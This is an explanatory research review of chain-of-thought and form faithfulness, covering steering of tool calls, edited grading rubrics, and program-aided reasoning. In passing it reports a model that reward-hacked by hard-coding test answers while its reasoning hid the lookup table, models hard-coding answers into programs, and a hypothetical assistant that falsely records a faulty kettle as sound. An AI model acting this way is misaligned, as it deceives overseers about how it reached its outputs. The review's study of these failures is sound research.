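Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, tested the timing on a larger agent, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. Without steering, it mostly used its tools to ask the user for help. Yap steered it towards acting independently and counted its other tool calls, such as web searches, across 50 scenarios. Steering throughout raised the count by 1.01 standard deviations, and steering only while the model processed the prompt raised it by 0.61. Steering only while the model wrote its response raised it by 0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

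This is the best evidence here that a disposition to act can form while a model reads the prompt. The result may not carry over to other models, because three quarters of this model's layers pass a running summary from token to token, which could preserve an early change unusually well. Yap also didn't steer the written reasoning separately from the actions or swap reasoning between runs.

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports contrary evidence from Qwen3-4B, one of the models in the original study. In several tasks involving risk and loss, steering only the model's reasoning had broadly similar effects on its choices to steering everything it wrote. Steering can therefore change this model's choices through its reasoning, a possibility that the tool-call experiment did not rule out.

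*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which studies answers, has the same problem. Cox and colleagues found their steering vector in activations before the reasoning, but applied it to every token afterwards, including the answer. Sometimes the steered model wrote correct premises and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow. They take this as a sign that the answer bypassed the reasoning, but accept that the vector may only have biased the final answer token. Their early probes were weakest on logic problems, where reasoning usually helped most, and they had little success steering the one reasoning model they tried.

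Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, made a much narrower change. They edited one layer at the last position of the prompt, using a vector derived from pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. For example, Qwen3-8B called a tool when asked to "write" a function but not when asked to "discuss" it. Adding the vector once, at its natural strength, made the model call a tool for every "discuss"-type request in the test set, and subtracting it prevented every call for "write"-type requests.

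The vector also worked inside long customer-service sessions with 16 to 43 tools. It suppressed 36.7% of calls and turned 70.0% of text replies into calls, while random vectors of the same size had these effects in 1.5% and 0% of cases, respectively. Gong and colleagues found that the instructions on how to format a call already strongly inclined the model to make one, and that verbs like "discuss" suppressed this default. For the shop, this suggests that the wording of the set-up could affect how often the assistant uses the eligibility program, whatever the customer writes.

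Gong and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning off. They edited the position just before the token that started the call, so the edit changed the choice at the moment the model made it. Making the same edit with reasoning on, then letting the model write without further edits, would come close to the experiment that Esakkiraja and colleagues need.

### Sampling the same prompt repeatedly

A simpler test is to run the same prompt several times, which needs no access to activations. The model's state before the first word is identical in every run, but sampling is random, so the reasoning can differ. If the model calls the volume control in six runs out of ten and not in the other four, the state before the reasoning can't have determined the choice.

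Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, used this design to study whether models refuse harmful requests. They generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, and five final responses from each chain. In all four models, responses from the same chain varied substantially less than responses from different chains for the same prompt, so for some prompts the outcome depended on which reasoning the model happened to write. When all the chains lead to the same outcome, the test can't distinguish between two explanations, since the model may have decided from the prompt or may have reached the same decision each time by reasoning.

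How often the outcome could go either way also matters. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found that turning reasoning on left the usual outcome, refusal or compliance, unchanged for 70 to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and prompt type. Like the tool-call study, it found a strong early signal that weakened during the reasoning and then recovered. Its text baseline used only the first word the model generated, so it doesn't address the objection about the prompt either.

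*Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares actions that a model chose after reasoning with actions it had to choose immediately, on tasks including BFCL and simulated household chores. Training improved both at about the same rate. The actions chosen after reasoning stayed better throughout, so the reasoning was still correcting some first choices. But when the team replaced the reasoning with text that supported a different action, models later in training were more likely to stick with the action they would have taken from the prompt alone.

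## Grading rubrics edited after the model has filled them in

When someone edits free-form reasoning, it is rarely clear what the new answer should be, so an unchanged answer has several possible explanations. A form with a scoring rule removes that uncertainty. If the marks in a rubric total six and someone changes one entry, we can calculate the new total and check whether the model gives it.

Developers increasingly have models fill in a form before giving a decision, a practice known as schema-guided reasoning. The developer chooses the form's fields in advance, such as rubric items or yes-or-no questions. Some software blocks any token that would break the format, which guarantees a complete form but not correct entries. Forms can improve accuracy. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1's accuracy on one classification task rose from 77% to 98% when the form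 had a field for reasoning before the label. Forms also seem to offer controllability, meaning that a person can reliably change the outcome by editing the entries. For example, a teacher who disagrees with one entry would correct it and expect the grade to change accordingly.

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) changed forms that models had filled in to test whether the decisions would change to match. Often they did not, unless a program calculated them.

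### A rubric worth eight marks

Suppose a student has to explain why each successive electron takes more energy to remove from a silicon atom. A model marks four rubric entries true or false and then grades the answer.

| The student's answer explains that | Marks | Model's entry | Edited entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| losing an electron reduces repulsion | 3 | True | False |
| the third and fourth electrons share a shell | 2 | True | True |
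| the fifth comes from a shell nearer the nucleus | 2 | False | False |
| attraction depends on charge and distance | 1 | True | True |

If $w_k$ is the number of marks for entry $k$, and $m_k$ is 1 for true and 0 for false, the rubric implies the grade

$$C(m) = \sum_k w_k m_k$$

The model's entries add up to 3 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 6. Flipping the first entry changes the total to 0 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. The researcher shows the model the edited rubric with the student's unchanged answer and has it write only the grade. A model that follows the rubric should write 3. If it writes 6 again, it has probably relied on the student's answer.

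Somov and colleagues define two measures over $N$ cases. Let $\hat m_i$ be the form the model fills in for case $i$, $\hat y_i$ its decision, $m_i^*$ the edited form and $\hat y_i^*$ the decision it gives after the edit. Then

$$F_{\text{ID}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[C(\hat m_i) = \hat y_i\big]$$

$$F_{\text{Strong}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[C(\hat m_i) = \hat y_i \ \text{and}\ C(m_i^*) = \hat y_i^*\big]$$

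$F_{\text{ID}}$ is self-consistency, the share of cases in which the decision matches the model's own form. $F_{\text{Strong}}$, or strong faithfulness, also requires the new decision to match the edited form. The gap is $\Delta = F_{\text{ID}} - F_{\text{Strong}}$.

In the silicon example, a model that writes 6 before the edit and 3 after it passes both measures, and one that writes 6 both times passes only the first. A model that first writes 5 fails both, even if it writes 3 after the edit. If a model grades ten students, matches its own rubric for eight of them and follows the edit for five of those eight, its scores are 0.8 and 0.5, and the gap is 0.3.

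### Four kinds of form

The team tested twelve open-weight models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Falcon and Gemma families. All date from 2024 or 2025, and the researchers switched off Qwen's reasoning mode, so no model could work anything out between the form and the decision. The models filled in four kinds of form:

- For RiceChem, they graded university chemistry answers with a checklist of six to eight items. The prompt told them to count the true items, so every item had the same weight.
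- For AVeriTeC, they answered up to seven yes-or-no questions about a claim, then called the claim supported or refuted.
- For TabFact, they translated a statement about a table into a formal query, then gave the result of running the query.
- For CRUXEval, they listed the value of each variable as a short Python function ran, then gave the function's output.

The researchers replaced each form the model had filled in incorrectly with the correct version, and introduced an error into each correct form. They placed the edited form at the start of the model's response, just before the decision, and the model wrote the rest.

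In one example published by Somov and colleagues, Qwen-3 8B correctly marked seven chemistry items true and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one item to false, the model gave 6. In another example, the model marked four items true but gave a grade of 6. Somov and colleagues describe that checklist as supporting a 6, but by the rule in the prompt it supports a 4. When they supplied the correct checklist, which had two true items, the model gave 2, following the rule it had broken with its own checklist.

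### How often the decision followed

The paper also reports how often the decision matched the edited form, including cases where the model had not been self-consistent beforehand.

| Model and dataset | Matches own form | Matches edited form | Matches both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 32B, RiceChem | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Qwen-3 8B, TabFact | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Falcon-3 7B, AVeriTeC | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
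| Qwen-3 32B, AVeriTeC | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2 2B, CRUXEval | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-235B, CRUXEval | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

On AVeriTeC, average self-consistency was about 0.72 and strong faithfulness about 0.49. These averages exclude Qwen3-235B, which got only 40% of the verdicts right, and none with the prompt that had the strongest instruction to follow the checklist. With two possible verdicts, a score of zero almost certainly means that the model didn't answer in the expected format. In the paper's eight-model table, the AVeriTeC averages are 0.74 and 0.27, so the size of the drop from self-consistency to strong faithfulness is uncertain.

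The gap makes models look less responsive to edits than they are. Qwen-3 32B followed the edited chemistry rubrics as often as its own, but its gap is still 0.10, because strong faithfulness requires two correct grades and the model sometimes got only one right. A model whose only errors were occasional counting slips would also have a gap. Somov and colleagues find a positive gap for every model and dataset in their eight-model table and conclude that the forms don't reliably control the decisions, but a positive gap alone can't support that conclusion.

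Comparing the first two columns is more informative. For the eleven models in the AVeriTeC average, consistency fell from 0.72 with their own checklists to 0.58 with the edited ones. Requiring consistency with both lowers the figure to 0.49. On RiceChem, the larger models showed little or no fall, while Gemma-2 2B went from 0.58 to 0.36. On CRUXEval, the pattern was reversed. The smallest models followed edited traces about as often as their own, which wasn't often, while Qwen3-235B fell from 0.74 to 0.16.

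### Corrections and introduced errors

Models were often more likely to follow an introduced error than a correction. The difference was clearest on RiceChem, smallest on AVeriTeC, and varied by model on TabFact. The Falcon models followed introduced errors more often than corrections on every dataset compared.

This doesn't necessarily mean that models prefer false entries. The researchers corrected only forms that the model had filled in incorrectly, and introduced errors only into forms that it had got right. The corrected cases were therefore probably harder for the model, and it may have misread the student's answer in many of them. That answer is still in the prompt when the model regrades, so the same misreading can affect the new grade. Corrections can also be larger than introduced errors. In the two chemistry examples, the correction changed two entries and the introduced error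 changed one.

The paper doesn't separate these explanations. Researchers could do so by using only forms that the model got wrong, correcting some and making a false change of the same size to others. If the model followed both equally often, the asymmetry would come from the choice of cases.

Whatever the cause, the difference matters to teachers because most of their edits are corrections. An average over both kinds of edit may overstate how often a model will follow teachers' edits.

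### Letting a program calculate the decision

In another version of the experiment, the model filled in the form and copied its entries into a call to a program, which applied the rule and gave the decision in the model's place. After an edit, the model had to copy the edited entries. This is a limited form of externalisation, since developers can also have a program solve a whole problem or have explicit rules choose an agent's actions.

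The gap fell below 0.03 for most combinations of model and dataset, and to 0.03 or less for every model on AVeriTeC. The exceptions were mainly small models. On RiceChem, the gap was still 0.26 for Gemma-2 2B and 0.18 for Falcon-3 3B, apparently because they had trouble writing a correct call. The smallest Llama model failed on CRUXEval even with the program.

The small gaps show that most models can copy a form, but not that the form reflects how the model judged the case. Suppose the refund assistant has to fill in "faulty" and "bought within a year", and a program approves the refund if both entries are yes. The customer's rude tone makes the model favour refusal, so it writes "faulty: no" even though the kettle leaks. It copies that entry correctly, and the program refuses the refund. If a researcher changes the entry to yes, the model copies the new entry, and the refund goes through.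 The assistant gets full marks on both measures, although its form wrongly records the kettle as not faulty and omits the effect of the customer's tone.

Accuracy can also fall when a program makes the decision instead of the model. Average accuracy fell from 49% to 28% on TabFact, from 59% to 50% on AVeriTeC and from 40% to 30% on CRUXEval, and hardly changed on RiceChem. Some calls to the program were probably malformed. A model that makes the decision itself can also look at the original input again and overrule a bad entry, which the program can't do.

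Filling in a form can itself reduce accuracy. On AVeriTeC, eleven models averaged 82% when they gave a verdict directly and 61% when they completed the checklist first. GPT-4.1's large gain came from a field where it could write free text, and a model can't write out its reasoning in a list of true-or-false entries.

### Calculation errors and answers taken from the input

Somov and colleagues give two explanations for decisions that don't follow the form. The model may be unable to do the calculation, such as counting the true items or running a query, without writing any working. Or it may bypass the form and decide from the original input. They cite the program's effect as evidence for both, attributing most of the gap to difficult calculation but the CRUXEval failures to bypassing. Using the program can't distinguish between the two explanations, because it does the calculation and also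 prevents the model from giving its own decision.

Comparing a model's performance on its own forms and on edited ones gives better evidence. An edit usually leaves the calculation about as hard, so a model that only has trouble calculating should do about equally well on both. Qwen-3 32B did so on RiceChem. On TabFact, Qwen-3 8B matched its own queries only 28% of the time, so it was already failing before any edits. Calculation is the more likely problem in these cases.

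The CRUXEval results suggest bypassing. In one of the paper's examples, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the correct trace has $y = 4$ and the output is 8. The researchers changed the trace to $y = 7$, so a model that followed it should have answered 14. Doubling 7 is no harder than doubling 4, so difficulty can't explain why Qwen3-235B followed so few of the edited traces. It probably worked out most of the answers from the code. A careful programmer who saw that 3 + 1 had become 7 would also disregard the trace, so this isn't necessarily a fault.

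The AVeriTeC results are harder to interpret because the prompt required models to base the verdict on the checklist but gave no rule for combining mixed answers. If an edit turned one of four supporting answers against a claim, the models had to infer the rule from solved examples, whereas the program already contained it. Some apparent bypassing may therefore come from uncertainty about the rule, although the effect of firmer instructions suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

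Models can also break a rule when they see only the scores. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave models finished scores for two responses on five criteria, but not the responses. A response won if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each was better on something, the model had to decline to choose. Six open-weight models with reasoning turned off handled every clear win and every tie correctly, but picked a winner in 9 to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. When the researchers swapped the two responses, 577 of those choices stayed the same, and all 577 went to the response that was better on more criteria. The instructions had explicitly banned choosing a winner that way.

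With reasoning on, three models tested by Pan and colleagues broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements. Reasoning might therefore have removed many of the calculation errors that Somov and colleagues' models made. It is less clear that it would stop those models from bypassing the form. Pan and colleagues' models had no original text that contradicted the scores, and a model that does have one might notice the contradiction more often when it reasons, and overrule the edit.

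### Firmer instructions and training

A model has little reason to follow an edit if it doesn't know the edit is deliberate. Somov and colleagues therefore tried telling models that someone might have altered the form, and that the form took priority over the original input. In the firmest version, they called the form "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH", even where it contradicted common sense.

The researchers conclude that instructions help little and unpredictably. With the firmest instructions, Qwen-3 8B's strong faithfulness rose from 0.52 to 0.63 on RiceChem but fell from 0.31 to 0.21 on AVeriTeC. Llama-3.1 8B's score fell on RiceChem and rose on AVeriTeC. Scores on TabFact barely changed.

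Larger models gained much more on AVeriTeC, though:

| Model | Standard prompt | Firmest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.75 |

The firmer prompt only specified which source to trust, without explaining how to combine the answers or making the calculation easier, so many of the larger models' earlier failures were probably cases of bypassing. The result also suggests that a developer using a capable model should at least try such an instruction. However, it may lower ordinary accuracy, since Qwen-3 32B's fell from 72% to 58% on AVeriTeC.

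The team also trained two models with direct preference optimisation, which makes a preferred response more likely and a rejected one less likely. The preferred response followed the edited form, and the rejected one repeated the original decision. Qwen-3 8B's strong faithfulness rose from 0.52 to 0.73 on RiceChem and from 0.30 to 0.37 on CRUXEval. Llama-3.1 8B's rose from 0.22 to 0.34 on CRUXEval, though its results there varied widely between training runs.

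Training had a different effect on Qwen-3 8B's fact-checking. On AVeriTeC, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and its self-consistency from 0.72 to 0.93, but its strong faithfulness went from 0.31 to 0.29. This can happen if a model gets better at reading the evidence. Its checklist and verdict are then both correct, so they agree, even if it never uses the checklist to reach the verdict. Failure to use the checklist shows up only when an edit makes the checklist and the evidence disagree.

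However, the gain in self-consistency may not come from the training. In the paper's eight-model table, the untrained Qwen-3 8B already has the same scores on AVeriTeC, 0.93 and 0.29. The two sets of results may come from different set-ups, but either way there is no sign that training made this model follow edited checklists more often.

### The front-door criterion

Somov and colleagues base their test on the front-door criterion, a rule from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal inference. It allows a researcher to estimate the effect of $X$ on $Y$ from observations alone, by using something that lies between them. Here $X$ is the input, $M$ the form and $Y$ the decision. Javidian and Valtorta, in *An Illustrated Proof of Front-Door Adjustment Theorem*, give three conditions, which in this case amount to:

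1. Every causal path from the input to the decision passes through the form.
2. No unblocked common cause links the input and the form.
3. Holding the input fixed blocks any common cause of the form and the decision.

The first condition requires that there be no direct path from the input to the decision. But the model can still read the student's answer when it writes the grade, and the experiment tests for this direct path. If models bypass the form, the criterion doesn't apply to them.

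The experiment is still sound because it doesn't need the front-door criterion. The researchers change the form themselves and hold the input fixed, so they don't have to infer the form's effect from observations. This shows how much the decision depends on the form for a given input, but not how much of the input's usual influence passes through the form, which the front-door method would need to establish.

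A direct path from the input to the decision wouldn't make a form unfaithful anyway. Cox and colleagues cite the blogger nostalgebraist's observation that a chain running only from question to reasoning to answer is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithful reasoning. A teacher who fills in a rubric honestly and then looks back at the student's answer before grading has used a direct path, but her rubric may still be accurate. The refund form with the false entry is inaccurate even though there was no direct path to the decision.

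### What a teacher or doctor can rely on

A teacher who corrects a rubric entry can rely on the new total if a program calculates it from the form she edited. Sending that form straight to the program is safest, because some small models made mistakes when copying entries. If the model gives the grade itself, she should check it by adding up the marks, because these experiments don't show that the model will follow her correction.

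She also can't assume that the entries she left alone are right. Even with the program, the twelve models gave the correct RiceChem grade for only 17 to 40% of answers. Newer models may do better, but a correct total is no evidence that the model read the student's answer correctly, so she has to read the answer herself to check.

Changing the marking rule is different from changing an entry. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EDIT*, altered mark schemes for school biology answers and compared the change in a model's mark with the change that the new scheme required:

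$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{change in the model's mark}}{\text{change required}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the model followed the change exactly. When the researchers moved the boundaries between mark bands, the ratio for Qwen3-8B without special training was off by 0.09 on average. When they rescaled the total number of points, a change that a program given the new scale would handle easily, it was off by 0.73. If rescaling should have raised a mark by 4, an error of 0.73 would mean it rose by about 1 or about 7. The best specially trained version was still off by 0.50. These figures exclude answers that the model gave zero marks, because none of the edits changes a zero.

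Some rubrics have no rule that a program could apply to turn the separate scores into an overall verdict. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a check on how well a model's scores on separate criteria predict its overall verdict, using the weights that fit best. The scores explained from 10% of the variation in verdicts for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 74% for GPT-4o-mini. Some of the remaining variation may be noise, but a teacher who changed one of R1-32B's scores would have little basis for predicting the new verdict.

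More recent models have a similar problem when nobody specifies how to weight the criteria. Pan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol compare responses that were each better on different criteria. With an explicit rule to decline, the model never picked a winner in 400 trials. Without a rule for such conflicts, it picked one in 176 trials, and in 119 of those it supplied the weighting or other assumption that the choice required without stating it.

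This is likely to matter in medicine. A risk score with fixed points for age, blood pressure and previous strokes works like the chemistry rubric, so a doctor can correct an entry and have a program recalculate the score. A list of findings that leads to a diagnosis usually has no agreed formula. If a doctor corrects one finding and the model's diagnosis stays the same, she can't tell whether the model ignored the correction or used it and correctly reached the same diagnosis. None of the four datasets in *Breaking the Chain* covers medicine, and the researchers chose them because each form determines a single correct decision.

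An exact rule for combining rubric entries can't settle disagreements about the entries themselves. Pan and colleagues applied one fixed rule to people's ratings of pairs of chatbot responses and compared the result with each person's own overall preference. The rule picked the response a person had rejected in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when it used that person's own scores on each criterion, and in 28.8% when it used the average of three other people's scores. Two teachers who read the same answer differently could give it different grades, even if the program adds up both rubrics correctly.

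## Mathematics handed to a program

In the rubric experiments, a developer wrote the scoring rule and the model only supplied the entries. In program-aided reasoning, the model writes the whole calculation as a program, and other software runs it to get the answer. That software is usually an interpreter, which runs code in a language such as Python, or a solver, which searches for an answer that satisfies a set of formal statements.

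Two groups published the idea in November 2022: Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) in *PAL* (Program-Aided Language models), and Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. Both had noticed that language models often broke a word problem into the right steps but got the arithmetic wrong. They mainly used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, and showed it a few solved examples whose steps were Python statements. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, extended the approach to problems that suit a logic language or an automatic planner better than Python.

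Writing programs helped most when the arithmetic was hardest. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Codex solved 65.6% by reasoning in prose and 72.0% by writing programs. When Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each question with a random one of up to seven digits, the prose score fell to 23.1% and the program score to 61.2%. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the prose reasoning was nearly identical for the small and large numbers, so the model had usually kept the same plan and failed at the arithmetic.

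### The unsold loaves

In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, a bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store. How many does it have left? A model might write:

```
baked = 200
sold = 93 + 39
returned = 6
left = baked - sold + returned
print(left)
```

Python prints 74. The model and the interpreter each settle part of this:

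| Choice | Made by |
|---|---|
| Which numbers in the story matter | Model |
| The 93 and the 39 are both sales | Model |
| Returned loaves count towards what is left | Model |
| 93 + 39 = 132 | Interpreter |
| 200 − 132 + 6 = 74 | Interpreter |

The paper contrasts this method with a chain of thought that answers 62. The arithmetic is correct, since 200 − 132 − 6 is 62, but the chain of thought subtracts the returned loaves instead of adding them. Python would also have returned 62 if the model had written a minus sign in the fourth line.

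### What running the program guarantees

If $x$ is the question, $z$ the program and $E$ the interpreter, the answer $\hat{y}$ comes about in two steps:

$$z \sim p(z \mid x), \qquad \hat{y} = E(z)$$

The interpreter in the second step receives only the program, not the question, whereas the chemistry models in the rubric experiments could look back at the student's answer when they gave the grade. A hint in the prompt, or anything else outside the program, can influence the answer only by changing the program. Anyone can also rerun the program and check that it gives the stated answer. Lyu and colleagues therefore call their method faithful by construction.

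The guarantee covers only the step from the program to the answer. *Logic-LM* (2023), which has a model translate logic problems for a solver, promises faithful reasoning "as long as the problem formulation is correct". Nothing in the design ensures that it is. This program answers a different question from the one about the bakery:

```
left = 200 - (93 + 39) - 6
print(left)    # prints 62
```

Nor does anything ensure that the program did the work. The model may have reached the answer already, in prose or in a forward pass, and written code that returns it:

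```
left = 74
print(left)    # prints 74
```

Here too the answer follows from the program, but the program doesn't show where 74 came from.

Changing an input exposes only one of these faults. If the bakery bakes 300 loaves instead of 200, the correct program prints 174 and the one with the wrong sign prints 162. Both outputs change with the input, as they should in a real calculation, so finding the wrong sign requires comparing the code with the story. The test does expose the last program, because it contains no 200 to change.

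Even a correct program doesn't show why the model wrote it that way. If a professor's hint had led the model to subtract the returned loaves, the program would contain the subtraction without any mention of the hint.

### Code against language

When a model does better with code, the reason could be that code sets out the problem more clearly, or that Python doesn't make arithmetic mistakes. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) had already divided such problems into planning, which produces a formal description, and execution, which works out the answer. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated the two explanations by adding a middle condition, in which the model wrote a program and worked out the answer by tracing through it in words, without running it. In the other two conditions, the model reasoned only in prose, or Python ran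 the same program.

The main test used six models, most of them small, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, on 1,113 problems from 40 tasks such as long arithmetic and finding shortest paths. A smaller test used two stronger models.

| Model | Prose | Program traced by model | Program run by Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six main models | 17.2% | 17.4% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% | 41.4% | 54.0% |
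| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7% | 73.4% | 77.5% |

For the six main models, writing code made almost no difference until Python ran it. Tong and colleagues express the advantage of running it as

$$\text{gain} = P(C)\,e - P(\text{not } C)\,r$$

where $C$ means that the program gives the right answer when Python runs it, $e$ is how often the model gets such a program wrong by tracing it, and $r$ is how often it reaches the right answer despite a failed program. The two terms came to 33.1% and 1.6%, a gain of 31.5 points. It follows that the models got the wrong answer from about two thirds of their own correct programs, and rescued only about 3% of the failed ones.

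The results for Claude Opus 4.6 are much less certain. The test had 350 problems, but Claude's percentages come from 330 scored answers in prose, 158 by tracing and 138 with Python. If the missing answers counted as wrong, its scores would be 50%, 33% and 31%, which reverses the order. GPT-5.4 has few missing answers and would still do best with Python, at 50%. It gains about 9 to 13 points from running the program instead of tracing it. That is a better guide to capable models than the 31.5 points for the six main models, since a model that calculates more accurately has less to gain from an interpreter.

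Chen and colleagues' comparison with a calculator also suggests that the software has to do the whole calculation. Correcting the sums in Codex's prose with an external calculator raised its GSM8K score only from 63.1% to 65.4%, compared with 71.6% when Codex wrote programs. They attribute the small gain to their software's rigid method of picking out sums, which missed many of them.

### Programs that answer another question

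An interpreter reports an error when code is malformed, but not when the code calculates the wrong thing. In Tong and colleagues' study, 70% of the failed program runs produced a wrong answer without crashing or running out of time. The causes included faulty algorithms and misread questions.

Some of the 70% may be due to grading problems. None of the six models got any answer right, by any method, on a group of five tasks that included sorting. All six should be able to write a sorting program, so the cause was probably the format of the answers or the way the benchmark scored them. The 70% is therefore an uncertain measure of bad translation, though this matters less for the comparison between methods.

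Chen and colleagues looked at failures by hand in 2022. They took 198 of Codex's wrong answers to financial questions about tables and text:

- In 47%, the program used wrong values, for example because the model had taken a figure from the wrong place.
- In 33%, the values were right but the calculation was wrong.
- In 15%, both were wrong.
- In the remaining 5%, the researchers thought the answer was actually correct.

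A current model would probably make fewer of these errors. But an interpreter can't catch any of them, because each program is a valid calculation, even though it doesn't solve the given problem.

Translation into formal logic is also difficult because a solver doesn't fill in what people leave unsaid. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, warns that information lost in translation can make a problem unsolvable, and cites the sentence "When a person reads a book, that person gains knowledge". Suppose the problem adds that Ana read *Emma*. A reader concludes at once that Ana gained knowledge, but a solver can do so only if the model also writes down that Ana is a person and *Emma* is a book.

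Translating a step twice can help reveal bad translations. *SymDiag* (2026) describes a system that turns each step of a chain of thought into two separate programs in Prolog, a logic language, restating the step more strictly before one of the translations. If the programs differ a lot, the system treats this as a sign of bad translation before considering bad reasoning. Agreement is only moderate evidence that the translations are right, since both could contain the same misreading. *SymDiag* also calls a chain of thought faithful if every step passes its checks. These checks test the chain's logic, but a model could write a chain that passes and still have reached its answer another way.

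### Programs that already contain the answer

Chen and colleagues found an early version of the other fault in program-aided reasoning. When they asked for a program without giving solved examples, the model sometimes reasoned in the comments, which Python ignores. They made the model slightly less likely to write the "#" that starts a comment, and its performance improved greatly. This encouraged it to put the calculation in the code, but couldn't stop it from working out a value internally and writing the result into the code.

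*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (November 2026) examines this fault in constraint problems, such as planning a trip or filling in a grid. A language model, used as an auditor, first checks whether the prose before the program already reaches an answer and whether that answer matches the program's output. A full answer counts even if the prose presents it only as a prediction of what the program will print.

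The auditor then looks for the answer in the code. A program is hard-coded if it prints an itinerary or grid that it doesn't compute. It is partly fixed if it computes the answer but the model made some of the decisions in prose and wrote them into the code. For example, a model asked to find a time when five people can meet might decide in prose that only Tuesday will work, then write a program that searches only Tuesday's slots. The program does search, but it can't show whether Wednesday would have been better. Partly fixed programs may be harder to notice than hard-coded ones, because most of the code does what it appears to do.

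Training can also reward hard-coding. In an experiment in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), Gemma3-4B learned to write programs that passed a set of visible tests. Many of its programs looked up the expected answers in a table and failed hidden tests with other inputs. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's reasoning often contained only generic remarks about debugging and didn't mention the table. With three modified training methods, the reasoning mentioned the table more often, although the model didn't necessarily stop using it. The program was better evidence than the reasoning, since anyone who read the code could see the table.

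### Correct output that the model ignores

In the original design, the interpreter's output is the answer. According to a survey by Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, developers have since moved from prompting models to use tools towards training them to do so, increasingly with reinforcement learning. A model trained this way typically decides when to run code, reads the result and continues reasoning. The last step then becomes

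$$\hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x, z, E(z))$$

The question is back in the formula, and the model is free to give an answer that the program didn't produce.

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, show this happening on a problem about the curve $y = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 - 9$. The model had to find the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve. Its reasoning gave 18, its program gave 17, and it answered 18. The program was right. If $u = x^2$, the squared distance is

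$$u + \left(\tfrac{u}{2} - 9\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{4}(u - 16)^2 + 17$$

which is smallest at 17.

To measure how common this is, the team had a language model review more than 32,000 responses from open-weight models. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong answers involved a conflict between the model's reasoning and the program's output, and in over half of the conflicts the model's answer followed its reasoning. In a closer look at four models on four sets of problems, the program had given the model a correct result in at least 15% of the wrong answers for every pairing of model and problem set.

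A model is sometimes right to ignore its program's result, because it may have translated the problem badly or the tool may be faulty. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, rightly ignored the result from a rigged code tool. Two of the models that Xu and colleagues tested had prompts that let them choose whether to believe the result.

The team's remedy uses the model's confidence in its own code. If $p_i$ is the probability of the most likely token at position $i$ of a program with $n$ tokens, the confidence is

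$$C = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

When $C$ is at least 0.96, the system inserts an instruction to believe the result into the model's reasoning. Otherwise, it inserts an instruction to reconsider. Across eight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points. When the team set the threshold so low that the models always accepted the program's result, accuracy fell, so not accepting it had sometimes been useful.

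The measure's obvious weakness is that a program can be easy to predict and still be wrong. The line `left = 74`, for example, might score very highly even when it is wrong. Xu and colleagues found that confidence was higher when another model gave a higher rating to the reasoning before the code. This helps to explain why the method works on average, but a high score doesn't show that a particular translation is correct.

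### From proof to program

A model can also rely on its program too much. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, studied competition problems where code helps but a full solution also needs an argument. They had GPT-5 pick out 1,679 such problems and tested seven models on 1,000 of them, with and without a Python tool. GPT-5 then compared each model's two solutions and chose the one with fewer errors. The researchers judged reasoning only where the final answer was correct.

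| Model | Accuracy without code | Accuracy with code | GPT-5 preferred solution without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 54.4% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 54.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 41.3% |

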